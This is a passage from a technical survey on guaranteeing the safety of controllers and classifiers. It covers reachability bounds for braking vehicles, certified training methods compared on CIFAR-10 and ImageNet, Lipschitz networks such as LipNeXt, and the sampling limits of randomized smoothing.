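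The long-run solution of the equation is V = d − v²/4, which is the gap left when the vehicle stops. To check this, note that V rises by 1 for each extra metre of distance and changes by −v/2 for each extra unit of speed. The distance changes at the rate −v and the speed at −2, so the max-min term is

1 × (−v) + (−v/2) × (−2) = 0.

V therefore no longer changes with time, as the equation requires. At 10 m/s, V is positive only if the obstacle is more than 25 m away.

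If the disturbance never actually exceeds 1 m/s², the vehicle can slow at 4 m/s² and needs only 12.5 m. The loose bound makes it brake twice as far from the obstacle as necessary. Where it has just 12.5 m of clear road, it has to drive at 7.1 m/s instead of 10. (Following-distance rules for automated cars use similar arithmetic.)

The required distance at 10 m/s is 100/(2(5 − D)), where D is the disturbance bound. Reducing D from 1 to 0 shortens this distance by 2.5 m, while reducing it from 4 to 3 shortens it by 25 m. At D = 5, no distance is enough. Better measurements therefore help most when the assumed disturbance is almost as strong as the brakes.

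### Four sources of looseness

The same vehicle can lose distance in four different ways. The last two rows assume a correct disturbance bound of 1 m/s².

| Source of looseness | What the calculation assumes | What is true | Distance demanded | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance bound | Pushes of up to 3 m/s² | Pushes never exceed 1 m/s² | 25 m | 12.5 m |
| Disturbance as an adversary | A push of 3 m/s² for the whole stop | 3 m/s² for at most one second, otherwise 1 m/s² | 25 m | 17 m |
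| Grid or set representation | 11 m/s, because speeds from 10 to 11 share a cell | 10 m/s | 15.1 m | 12.5 m |
| Simplified dynamics | Brakes as weak as when hot, 4 m/s² | The brakes are cold and provide 5 m/s² | 16.7 m | 12.5 m |

Tightening the disturbance bound requires measurements, because engineers can't work out how hard the wind blows through more computation. Some systems learn the bound while operating. Althoff and colleagues describe a check that the model's reachable sets include all recorded behaviour of the real system. A recording outside the sets proves that the bound is too small, but passing the check doesn't prove that it is large enough, however many recordings are used.

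The adversary assumption lets the modeled wind respond to the controller because, as Bansal and colleagues explain, one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for the chosen control. It does not mean that real wind reacts to the controller. If every pattern of pushes within the bound can occur, the assumption adds no looseness to a worst-case guarantee. It does add looseness if strong gusts never last more than a second. To remove that looseness, engineers have to establish the time limit and then add a state variable that records how much longer the gust can last, which makes the computation larger. Treating the wind as random can also reduce the looseness, but the guarantee then becomes statistical.

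More computation can remove the looseness that comes from sets and grids, by using finer cells, more generators or more pieces. An ordinary grid solver, however, only approximates V, and its estimate can be too high or too low. It might therefore mark a dangerous state as safe unless engineers add a margin for the numerical error, and a larger margin than necessary makes the bound looser.

Correcting simplified dynamics may take more computation, more knowledge or both. If engineers know how heat weakens the brakes and the vehicle can measure their temperature, they can add temperature to the model. If they don't know the effect of heat, they have to test the brakes first. Engineers can also simplify a model deliberately. Bansal and colleagues describe FaSTrack, which plans a drone's path with a simple model and uses a Hamilton-Jacobi game to bound how far the real drone can stray from it.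 If that bound is 0.5 m, the drone can't use a gap narrower than a metre plus its own width, even where it would stay within 10 cm of the path.

### How the cost grows with dimension

A grid with 100 points per state variable has a million points for three variables, a trillion for six and 10²⁰ for ten. At eight bytes per point, the six-variable grid takes 8 terabytes. Halving the spacing in six dimensions multiplies the number of points by 64 and usually requires shorter time steps. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) puts the practical limit at about five dimensions. Neural networks can replace the grid for larger systems, but their approximations need separate checks before they can support a guarantee.

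This limit also affects the other sources of looseness. Adding the brake temperature and the remaining length of a gust to the braking model would increase it from two dimensions to four, with 10,000 times as many points. Engineers may therefore leave out facts they know and accept a looser bound.

### Splitting a system into subsystems

Some systems can avoid most of this burden. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) studies a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. Its state consists of two position coordinates, x and y, and its heading. The changes in x and y each depend only on the heading, so the car splits into two subsystems, one with x and the heading and the other with y and the heading. Each is self-contained, meaning its motion doesn't depend on any variable outside it.

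Suppose the car must not be inside a square obstacle at a particular moment. It is inside only if both x and y are in their forbidden ranges, so keeping either one outside is enough. If the car can be steered to keep x outside its range, that steering works whatever happens to y. A state is therefore dangerous exactly when it is dangerous in both subsystems, and the split adds no looseness. With 251 grid points per variable, the full calculation took about 80 minutes and the split one about 30 seconds, and the resulting sets were indistinguishable.

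The split fails if the car must avoid two walls, one that limits x and one that limits y. It might avoid the first only by turning left and the second only by turning right. Each subsystem can then avoid its own wall, but the car can't turn both ways at once. Combining the results would mark a dangerous state as safe, so the method would be unsound, which is worse than being loose. Splitting is exact for this kind of problem if the subsystems have separate controls and no shared disturbance.

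When subsystems share a disturbance, splitting the model overestimates danger more but remains sound, at least for the square obstacle. Each subsystem's calculation uses the wind that is worst for its own coordinate, although the real car faces only one wind. Chen and colleagues also split a 10-dimensional drone model into parts with four, four and two variables, with a separate wind limit of 0.5 m/s along each horizontal axis. If the real limit is a total horizontal wind speed of 0.5 m/s, the split model also allows for a diagonal wind of 0.71 m/s.

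The calculation is harder for a whole period than for one moment. The steered car's x might be in the forbidden range after one second and its y after two, without the car ever touching the obstacle. Combining the two subsystems' tubes would count this as a collision. Chen and colleagues avoid the error by combining the sets for each moment first and then joining the results. They prove that this is exact if none of the combined sets is empty. Otherwise, they don't know whether the result can leave out some dangerous states.

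Researchers disagree about how often systems can be split this way. Chen and colleagues call such decompositions common, while *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (2018) calls self-contained subsystems a strong assumption. If a subsystem depends on an outside variable, engineers can treat that variable as a disturbance. In the braking example, a calculation that tracks only distance and treats speed as anything from 0 to 10 m/s must assume 10 m/s for the whole stop. Because the worst-case stop takes five seconds, the calculation requires 50 m instead of 25 m.

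A second pass can remove some of this looseness. Under full braking, the speed after t seconds is at most 10 − 2t m/s, and using this limit in the distance calculation brings the requirement back to 25 m. Althoff and colleagues describe the same technique for larger systems, where the range computed for each part becomes a time-varying input to the others.

It works perfectly here because distance depends on speed but speed doesn't depend on distance. In the rotating system, each variable affects the other. A program that tracks the two separately and exchanges their ranges at every step is doing interval arithmetic, so its bounds again grow 16-fold in a single turn.

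## Experiments on training classifiers to be certifiable

A vehicle's physics is fixed, so engineers who find a reachability bound too loose have to improve the model or the calculation. With a classifier, they can also train the network until even crude bounds on it are tight. Researchers call this certified training and judge it by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation would change the classification. Standard accuracy is the share it classifies correctly without perturbation.

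### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that tighter bounds can be worse for training a network, even though they certify more images on a given network. They trained the same small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with five different relaxations. Each pixel's brightness could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored each relaxation's tightness on a network with ordinary training by measuring how many images it could certify as the perturbation grew, then calculating the area under that curve.

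| Relaxation used in training | Tightness score (higher is tighter) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest relaxation gave the best network. In further tests on four image collections, a tighter relaxation beat IBP only once, by 0.7 points.

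Jovanović and colleagues also proved that, with a perfect training algorithm, a strictly tighter relaxation could not score lower than a looser one. On any network, the tighter relaxation certifies every image that the looser one certifies, so its best network must score at least as high. hBox is provably tighter than IBP, yet on a second MNIST network, training with hBox reached 57.0% and training with IBP reached 74.0%. hBox would have certified at least 74.0% of the images on the IBP-trained network, so the 17-point gap arose because training with hBox failed to find a much better set of weights.

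### Jumps and dips in the training objective

Training lowers a number called the objective (machine learning researchers usually call it the loss), which is small when the network does well. At each step, the algorithm calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the objective, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. This works badly if the objective has sudden jumps or many shallow dips.

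Jovanović and colleagues show how a tight relaxation can create a jump in the computed bound. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, where the input x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum output is 1. CROWN replaces the ReLU's lower edge with one of two straight lines, choosing the one that encloses less area. When w is 0 or less, it uses ReLU(z) ≥ 0, and the lower bound on the output is 1. When w is above 0, it uses ReLU(z) ≥ z, and the bound is w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w rises past 0, although the true minimum doesn't change. Just below 0 the bound is constant, so its gradient doesn't warn the training algorithm of the drop. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of 1 for every w in this range.

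The dips come from what the researchers call sensitivity. If the first layer's weights shift steadily in one direction, interval bounds change along straight segments. DeepZ and CROWN instead multiply by ratios such as u/(u − l), where l and u are the limits on a neuron's input. These ratios compound from layer to layer, so the resulting bound is a ratio of two polynomials. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the researchers' formula allows a degree of up to 60,000, and a curve that complicated can have many places where training can get stuck.

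Of the five relaxations, hBox has jumps, DeepZ is sensitive, two others have both faults, and only IBP has neither. The researchers tried to fix the tighter relaxations one fault at a time, but the fixes often made something else worse, and none of the modified versions beat IBP.

Looser bounds still lower certified accuracy when nothing else changes. In another experiment, the researchers widened every interval by a fixed amount on each side before each ReLU, which kept the bounds continuous. Certified accuracy fell from 85.4% with a widening of 0.01 to 80.0% with a widening of 1 and 13.4% with a widening of 5. They used the same bounds to train and check each network, so the drop reflects both worse training and weaker certificates.

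### Smoothing the objective

A comparison of five relaxations can't establish that jumps and dips cause the paradox, since the relaxations differ in other ways too. A better test is to smooth the objective while leaving the relaxation alone. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, did this by replacing the objective L at weights θ with its average over nearby weights:

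L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + e)], where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

They proved that, if L doesn't grow too fast, the average has no jumps and its dips are shallower. Unlike randomized smoothing, this method adds noise to the weights instead of the images, and only during training. If σ is too small, the noise leaves the dips in place, and if it is too large, the noise flattens the minimum that training is meant to find.

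The average is impossible to calculate exactly, so the researchers estimated its gradient. At each step, their first method compares L(θ + e) with L(θ − e) for many random changes e and combines the results to move the weights in the better direction. The table gives certified accuracy for networks of one small architecture, all checked with the same branch-and-bound verifier.

| Images and perturbation | IBP, ordinary training | CROWN, ordinary training | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
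|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

Smoothing reversed the order in all four tests, which is good evidence for the explanation. But at the two larger perturbations, IBP with ordinary training was still the best of the four combinations. The smoothing method is a weak training algorithm because it explores only a few directions at a time, and this is probably why it made the IBP networks 3 to 4 points worse.

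The clearest case was an even smaller MNIST network. Ordinary CROWN training gave it a certified accuracy of 68.5%, and smoothing raised this to 85.0%, above the 82.5% from ordinary IBP training. The two CROWN runs used the same architecture, relaxation and verifier, so at least 16 points of the original shortfall came from training.

A second method, up to 40 times faster, averages the slopes at a couple of randomly shifted weight settings. With it, CROWN reached 59.3% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 in a network of 1.25 million weights, 3 points more than a leading interval-based method. The field's standard test network has about 17 million weights, and calculating its CROWN bounds at every training step required too much computation. Balauca and colleagues also say that the paradox may have other, undiscovered causes.

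### Training on objectives that understate the danger

The leading methods for large networks keep interval arithmetic and reduce its influence. They build on two objectives, both of which depend on the lead of the correct class over each other class i. If the leads are mᵢ, the usual objective is

L = ln(1 + Σ e^(−mᵢ)).

Adversarial training attacks each image and computes the loss L_attack from the leads at the worst point the attack finds. The attack may miss a worse point, so L_attack can be lower than the true worst-case loss but can't exceed it. IBP training computes L_IBP from interval lower bounds on the leads, so L_IBP can't be below the true worst-case loss.

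Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced a method called SABR that applies interval arithmetic to a small box near the attack point. If ε is the allowed change per pixel, the box extends λε in each direction, with λ between 0 and 1. Its objective is

L_SABR = L_IBP computed over the box of radius λε around x′,

where x′ is the attack point, moved back just far enough for the box to fit inside the allowed region. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100, ε is 8 steps and λ is 0.25. If the attack raises the pixel to 108, SABR centres its box on 106 and covers 104 to 108, while IBP would cover 92 to 108. With λ = 1 the method is IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

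Müller and colleagues proved that halving the input box more than halves the average width of a ReLU layer's output when the layer's inputs are more often negative than positive, as they found in trained networks.

TAPS, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) describe it in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, divides the network into two parts, f₁ and f₂. Interval arithmetic calculates a box B that contains every possible output of f₁, and an attack then searches B for the point v that is worst for f₂:

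L_TAPS = L(f₂(v)), with v the worst point the attack finds in B.

The intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and the attack may underestimate it, so the errors partly cancel. A variant called STAPS starts from a small box, as SABR does.

MTL-IBP is simpler. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, took a weighted sum:

L_MTL = (1 − α)L_attack + αL_IBP.

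None of these objectives is a sound bound on the worst case. Suppose an image has only one competing class, and the correct class leads it by 1 at the attack point. The true smallest lead is 0.5, and interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −5. The attack objective is then 0.31, the true worst case is 0.47 and the interval objective is 5.01. With α = 0.01, MTL-IBP trains on a value of 0.36, which is below the true worst case.

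The guarantee still holds because it doesn't depend on the training objective. A sound verifier checks the network after training, and only the verifier's proofs count towards certified accuracy. A poor objective can make the network inaccurate or hard to verify without making any certificate false.

The verifier does have to be precise. Müller and colleagues trained networks with a range of box sizes and checked each network with several verifiers. For IBP-trained networks, the choice of verifier made little difference. As the boxes shrank, the share of images that interval arithmetic could certify fell quickly, while the share that branch and bound could certify rose before falling.

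Their counts of unstable neurons, which branch and bound may have to split, suggest why. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, unstable neurons made up 1.2% of all neurons after IBP training, 3.7% after SABR and 65.5% after adversarial training. SABR therefore leaves the verifier more work than IBP does, but far less than adversarial training does. In exchange, SABR raised standard accuracy from the 66.8% previously published for IBP to 79.2%, and certified accuracy from 52.9% to 62.8%.

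De Palma and colleagues tested whether these methods work because they estimate the true worst case more accurately. They approximated the exact worst case by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each competing class. The setting with the most accurate estimate was not always the best one. Overestimates worked better at a perturbation of 2/255 and underestimates at 8/255. The best α was between 0.001 and 0.01 for the smaller perturbation and about 0.5 for the larger one. After careful tuning, SABR, MTL-IBP and two similar methods performed about equally well, so the ability to adjust the mixture seems to matter more than the exact formula.

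### Learning from a teacher that verifiers can't certify

Adversarial training produces networks that are more accurate and that resist attacks better than certified training does, but verifiers can prove very little about them. Melis and colleagues used such a network as a teacher for a certifiable one. Their method, AD-CERT, shows the teacher an unaltered image and the student an attacked version of it, and trains the student to give the same probabilities as the teacher. The objective is

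L = (1 − α) KL(teacher(x) ‖ student(x_attack)) + αL_IBP.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ tᵢ ln(tᵢ/sᵢ), where tᵢ and sᵢ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to class i. It is zero when they give every class the same probability.

The teacher's probabilities also give the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 80% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the student's ideal lead for "cat" over "dog" is ln 8, or about 2.1, whereas the usual objective always rewards a larger lead. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes training smoother, though they didn't test this explanation separately.

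The table compares AD-CERT with earlier methods. Each cell gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy. TinyImageNet is a harder dataset, with 200 kinds of object.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 26.8% / 19.8% |
| SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 30.6% / 21.0% |
| TAPS or STAPS | 77.1% / 64.2% | 50.0% / 35.3% | 30.6% / 22.3% |
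| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 36.0% / 27.7% |
| CC-DIST | 81.6% / 64.6% | 55.1% / 35.5% | 43.8% / 27.9% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |

At 2/255, AD-CERT gains 11.7 points of standard accuracy and 9.1 points of certified accuracy over IBP, with the same kind of worst-case guarantee. Balauca and colleagues report that the IBP network was 56.1% accurate under attack, so a perfect verifier could have certified only 0.1 points more for that network. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from training a better network.

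CC-DIST also uses an adversarially trained teacher, but the student copies its features, the values that enter the network's last layer. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, added this penalty to the objective:

β Σ max((lᵢ − tᵢ)², (uᵢ − tᵢ)²).

Here tᵢ is the teacher's value for feature i, and β is the weight of the penalty. The limits lᵢ and uᵢ blend the student's value under attack with its interval bounds, in proportions set by α. The rest of the objective comes from CC-IBP, a method related to MTL-IBP that averages the leads before calculating L.

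De Palma repeated the training six times with and without the teacher. At 2/255, the teacher raised average standard accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, and both gains exceeded the statistical uncertainty. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose by 1 percentage point, but certified accuracy didn't clearly change.

Melis and colleagues compared the two methods using the same teacher, software and verifier. At 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.2% of images and CC-DIST 59.8%. However, CC-DIST's accuracy under attack was higher, at 70.0% against 68.4%, so its network may have been just as robust but harder to verify. Tuning may also explain part of the difference in certified images, because both methods used settings chosen for AD-CERT, and De Palma's own CC-DIST network had reached 64.6%.

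### Where the remaining accuracy goes

Attack accuracy is the share of images still classified correctly under the strongest attacks tried, and it helps separate the remaining losses. The true share of images on which a network is robust lies between its certified accuracy and its attack accuracy. Melis and colleagues report both figures for AD-CERT's teachers and students.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
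|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | almost none |
| Student, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| Teacher, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | almost none |
| Student, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

At 2/255, a perfect verifier would raise the student's certified accuracy by at most 3.3 points. Another 10.8 points separate its standard accuracy from its attack accuracy. These are images on which an attack succeeded, so the student cannot be proven safe on them.

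Engineers currently can't use the teacher itself because they have no practical way to prove it safe. If the teacher is as robust as the attacks suggest, engineers with a perfect verifier could use it in place of the student and gain 9.5 points of standard accuracy and 7.3 points of certified accuracy. Under that assumption, the gap between teacher and student is a loss from loose bounds, though a better training method might close some of it without any change to the verifier. If stronger attacks would break the teacher, the true loss is smaller.

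At 8/255, the student has 19.9 points less standard accuracy than its teacher, but even a perfect verifier could add less than 1 point to its certified accuracy. Engineers therefore need either a way to certify networks like the teacher or a way to train more accurate networks that are still easy to certify. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this perturbation size. A specialised architecture that limits how quickly outputs can change has certified 40.4% of the images, which at least shows that the students are well short of what is possible.

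The "almost none" in the table rests on little evidence. Melis and colleagues tried to certify only the first ten images for each teacher, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and succeeded with none. De Palma checked 500 images for similar teachers and certified 1.2% at 2/255 and none at 8/255, which supports the CIFAR-10 entries. On TinyImageNet, though, De Palma certified 17.4% for the teacher, so failing on ten images there doesn't mean the true figure is close to zero.

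### Retuning the older methods

Most published comparisons give one result per method, although every method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of results where neither accuracy can rise without lowering the other. On each test, an automated search adjusted all the important settings of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, using 300 training runs per method.

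The older methods were better than their reputation. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6 points of standard accuracy over the best published result. One reason was that later researchers had dropped a gradual transition from ordinary to certified training, which the search showed to be important. Among newer methods, SABR gained more than a point in both standard and certified accuracy at 2/255, and MTL-IBP gained about 2 points in both on TinyImageNet. AD-CERT leads MTL-IBP there by only half a point of certified accuracy, so the ranking in the table might change if the methods were tuned equally.

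Even after retuning, SABR and MTL-IBP were clearly ahead at the smaller perturbations. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front, and the differences between them were modest. IBP and CROWN-IBP were best for high standard accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP were better for high certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large perturbations has stalled. The table of AD-CERT's results fits this conclusion, since certified accuracy at 8/255 varies by only 0.6 points from IBP to AD-CERT.

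More verification time would not have changed much. On CIFAR-10, cutting the time limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 left the fronts the same, even though it reduced the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208.

Kaulen and colleagues also examined a more basic problem. Researchers in this field often choose their settings using the same test images on which they report results, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. De Palma and colleagues openly did so in their main comparison, to match common practice. When Kaulen and colleagues instead chose settings on separate images taken from the training set, every front was worse than the one tuned on the test set. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overstated how well the methods work on new images. Setting aside a fifth of the training images might account for part of the drop,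 if it left the networks with fewer images to learn from.

Tuning on test images inflates the estimate of how often the network will be both correct and certifiable on new images. It doesn't invalidate any individual certificate, because a proof about a particular image holds regardless of how engineers chose the network.

### Differences between random seeds

Training also depends on the seed, a number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the images. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. All had a standard accuracy of about 99.5%. When each pixel could change by 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of the test inputs on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks.

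Le and Cao point out that this spread is larger than the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, including one by Müller and colleagues. The comparison is misleading because Le and Cao used ordinary training, not training meant to make networks certifiable. They also chose a perturbation near the point where proofs begin to fail. Average certification fell from 81.6% at a perturbation of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so small differences between networks could have large effects. Without attack accuracies, the experiment can't show whether the unlucky networks were less robust or only harder to verify.

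Each network was tested on only 100 inputs, but the choice of inputs doesn't explain the spread on MNIST. Networks that did well on one half of the inputs almost always did well on the other half, with correlations of at least 96.6%. On a second task, detecting frost in pictures of Mars, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%, so choosing the seed with the best score there would be a poor way to get a network that is easy to certify on new images.

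Certified training is much more consistent. For CC-IBP at 2/255, De Palma's six runs averaged 63.5% certified accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.25 points. Random variation on that scale can't account for the 9-point gain from IBP to AD-CERT, but it matters for the smaller differences between recent methods. At 8/255, AD-CERT leads CC-DIST by 0.3 points in the main comparison, but Melis and colleagues report certified accuracies of both 35.8% and 35.6% for AD-CERT with the same settings.

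## Experiments on Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing

Certified training pushes a network's weights towards values that suit a crude verifier. Designers can instead choose a type of classifier that comes with a good bound. In a Lipschitz network, every layer limits how fast the scores can change, so running the network once produces a certificate. A smoothed classifier takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, and its certificate depends on the size of the majority.

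### Why multiplying layer constants gives a loose bound

A function F has a Lipschitz constant of L if moving the input any distance moves the output at most L times as far:

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Distances here are ℓ2 distances. If the winning class leads the runner-up by m, no perturbation shorter than

R = m / (√2 L)

can change the answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that the network already computes m when it classifies the image, so the certificate costs almost nothing extra. The difficulty is finding a good value for L. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so the usual shortcut is to multiply the constants of the separate layers.

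Suppose a network has ten layers. The odd-numbered ones stretch the first coordinate by a factor of 1.5 and shrink the second by the same factor, and the even-numbered ones do the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1.5, so the product is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. That bound would be exact only if every layer stretched the same direction. Here each pair of layers cancels out, so the network's true constant is 1. For an image with a lead of 1, the product gives a certified radius of 0.012, while the true constant gives 0.71.

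Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. An orthogonal matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, so it rotates or reflects its input without changing any distance. The joint Lipschitz constant of ten such layers is 1, which equals the product of their individual bounds. The network's bound can still be loose because the nonlinear functions between the layers may bring points closer together.

The drawback of an orthogonal layer is that it can't amplify a faint feature that separates two classes, or shrink an irrelevant one. *LiST* argues that fixing the Lipschitz constant at 1 often keeps a network from producing the large leads that certificates need. In principle this limit need not be a handicap, at least with two classes. The signed distance from the boundary between them has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and Brau and colleagues explain that a network computing it would have exact certificates. The practical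 problem is to find layers and training methods that closely approximate this distance.

Image networks usually rely on convolutions, which replace each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels in its neighbourhood. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, considered convolutions that wrap around at the image's edges and act on one channel at a time (a channel is one of the numbers a network stores for each position). They proved that such a convolution preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. A distance-preserving convolution can therefore shift the image and flip the sign of its values, but it can't blur the image or pick out edges.

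### LipNeXt

LipNeXt works within this restriction and uses shifts instead of convolutions. Each block shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel (a sixteenth of all channels in each of four directions) and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Removing the shifts lowered standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

The other innovation is in training. An ordinary training step adds a correction to each matrix, which leaves it no longer orthogonal. Many earlier methods trained an unrestricted matrix and converted it into an orthogonal one at every step, which takes a lot of computation. LipNeXt multiplies each matrix by a small rotation instead:

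W ← W exp(A), where Aᵀ = −A.

For any such A, exp(A) is orthogonal, so W stays orthogonal. When the step is small, the program approximates exp(A) by I + A + A²/2. To stop the errors from building up, it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training images. This also keeps the guarantee valid, since a Lipschitz constant slightly above 1 would make the certificates slightly too large.

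The table shows results on ImageNet.

| Network | Parameters | ℓ2 radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
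| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

All these networks have the same kind of worst-case guarantee, but LipNeXt is about 40 times as large as LiResNet. CIFAR-10 provides a fairer test of the design, because Hu and colleagues also trained a LipNeXt there with 64 million parameters, close to the 68 million of a BRONet. The two had about the same standard accuracy, and LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 0.6 points higher at a radius of 36/255 and 3.4 points higher at 108/255. Much of the ImageNet gain therefore probably comes from size. The new training method makes that size practical. A pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet.

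Hu and colleagues also varied the network's shape, using 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a radius of 1. They widened a 32-layer network, and certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, gaining 1.6 to 2.0 points each time the number of parameters doubled. Adding layers helped less. At a fixed width, certified accuracy was 26.2% with 32 layers, 26.9% with 64 and 26.8% with 128.

On the full ImageNet, doubling the network from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters raised certified accuracy at this radius by only 1.3 points. At that rate, reaching 40% would take more than 13 further doublings. Small datasets also limit certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, quadrupling the network to 256 million parameters raised standard accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Training on extra images from a generative model removed this problem, and a network with 512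 million parameters then reached 55.8%.

Hu and colleagues don't report accuracy under attack, so the 18.6-point gap between standard and certified accuracy at radius 1 on ImageNet doesn't separate images that an attack could make the model misclassify from images that are safe but lack a certificate.

### Noise and sampling limits in smoothing

A smoothed classifier's certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), grows with the noise level σ and with p, the probability that the base classifier chooses the winning class for a noisy copy of the input. But stronger noise lowers accuracy, and when p is estimated from 100,000 copies at 99.9% confidence, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

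If all N votes agree, the lower confidence limit on p is α^(1/N), where α is the allowed probability of error. For any smaller p, a unanimous vote would have a probability below α. A million copies would raise the cap on the radius only to about 4.3σ. At σ = 0.5, 100,000 copies allow no certificate beyond a radius of 1.9. In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested standard smoothing with σ up to 0.5 and found that it certified no images at radius 2.

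Taking this many samples is slow. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test images takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or about 110 seconds per image.

### Tighter certificates for the same classifier

The standard certificate uses only p, the probability that the classifier is right on a noisy copy of the image, so it must hold for even the worst classifier with that p. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also measures how often the classifier is right under a second noise distribution, for example one that stays within a set distance of the image. If the classifier is nearly always right on these closer copies, most of its mistakes must lie farther away, where they weaken the certificate less.

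To keep the comparison fair, Li and colleagues divided the usual 100,000 samples between the two distributions and kept the confidence at 99.9%. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 2 rose from 13.7% to 18.7% with the same training method, and gains on that dataset were typically 2 to 5 percentage points. These gains came from a tighter proof, with no weakening of the guarantee.

In theory the gain could be much larger. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the closer copies, the certified radius is at least 0.02σ√d for a large enough number of pixel values d. For an ImageNet photograph this is about 7.8σ, twice the standard sampling cap. But no finite sample can establish that a classifier never errs, and Li and colleagues found that this uncertainty quickly suppresses the radius's growth with d. Their method also uses a special noise distribution, and ordinary Gaussian noise with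 the best training methods and the standard certificate did as well or slightly better.

A certificate can also use the gradient, which describes how the vote changes as the image moves. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that knowing all the derivatives at one point would make the certificate exact, except for images where no class has a majority. Using just the first derivative improved certified accuracy only marginally in ℓ2, but much more for attacks confined to one colour channel. This is because the gradient shows that some directions are safer than others, whereas an ordinary ℓ2 certificate depends on the least safe direction.

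Estimating the whole gradient for an ImageNet photograph would take nearly a trillion samples. Mohapatra and colleagues estimated only certain summaries of it, such as its length, using 1.25 million samples per photograph. Their small ℓ2 gains suggest that for Gaussian noise, better classifiers are more promising than slightly better certificates.

### Changing what the smoothed classifier sees

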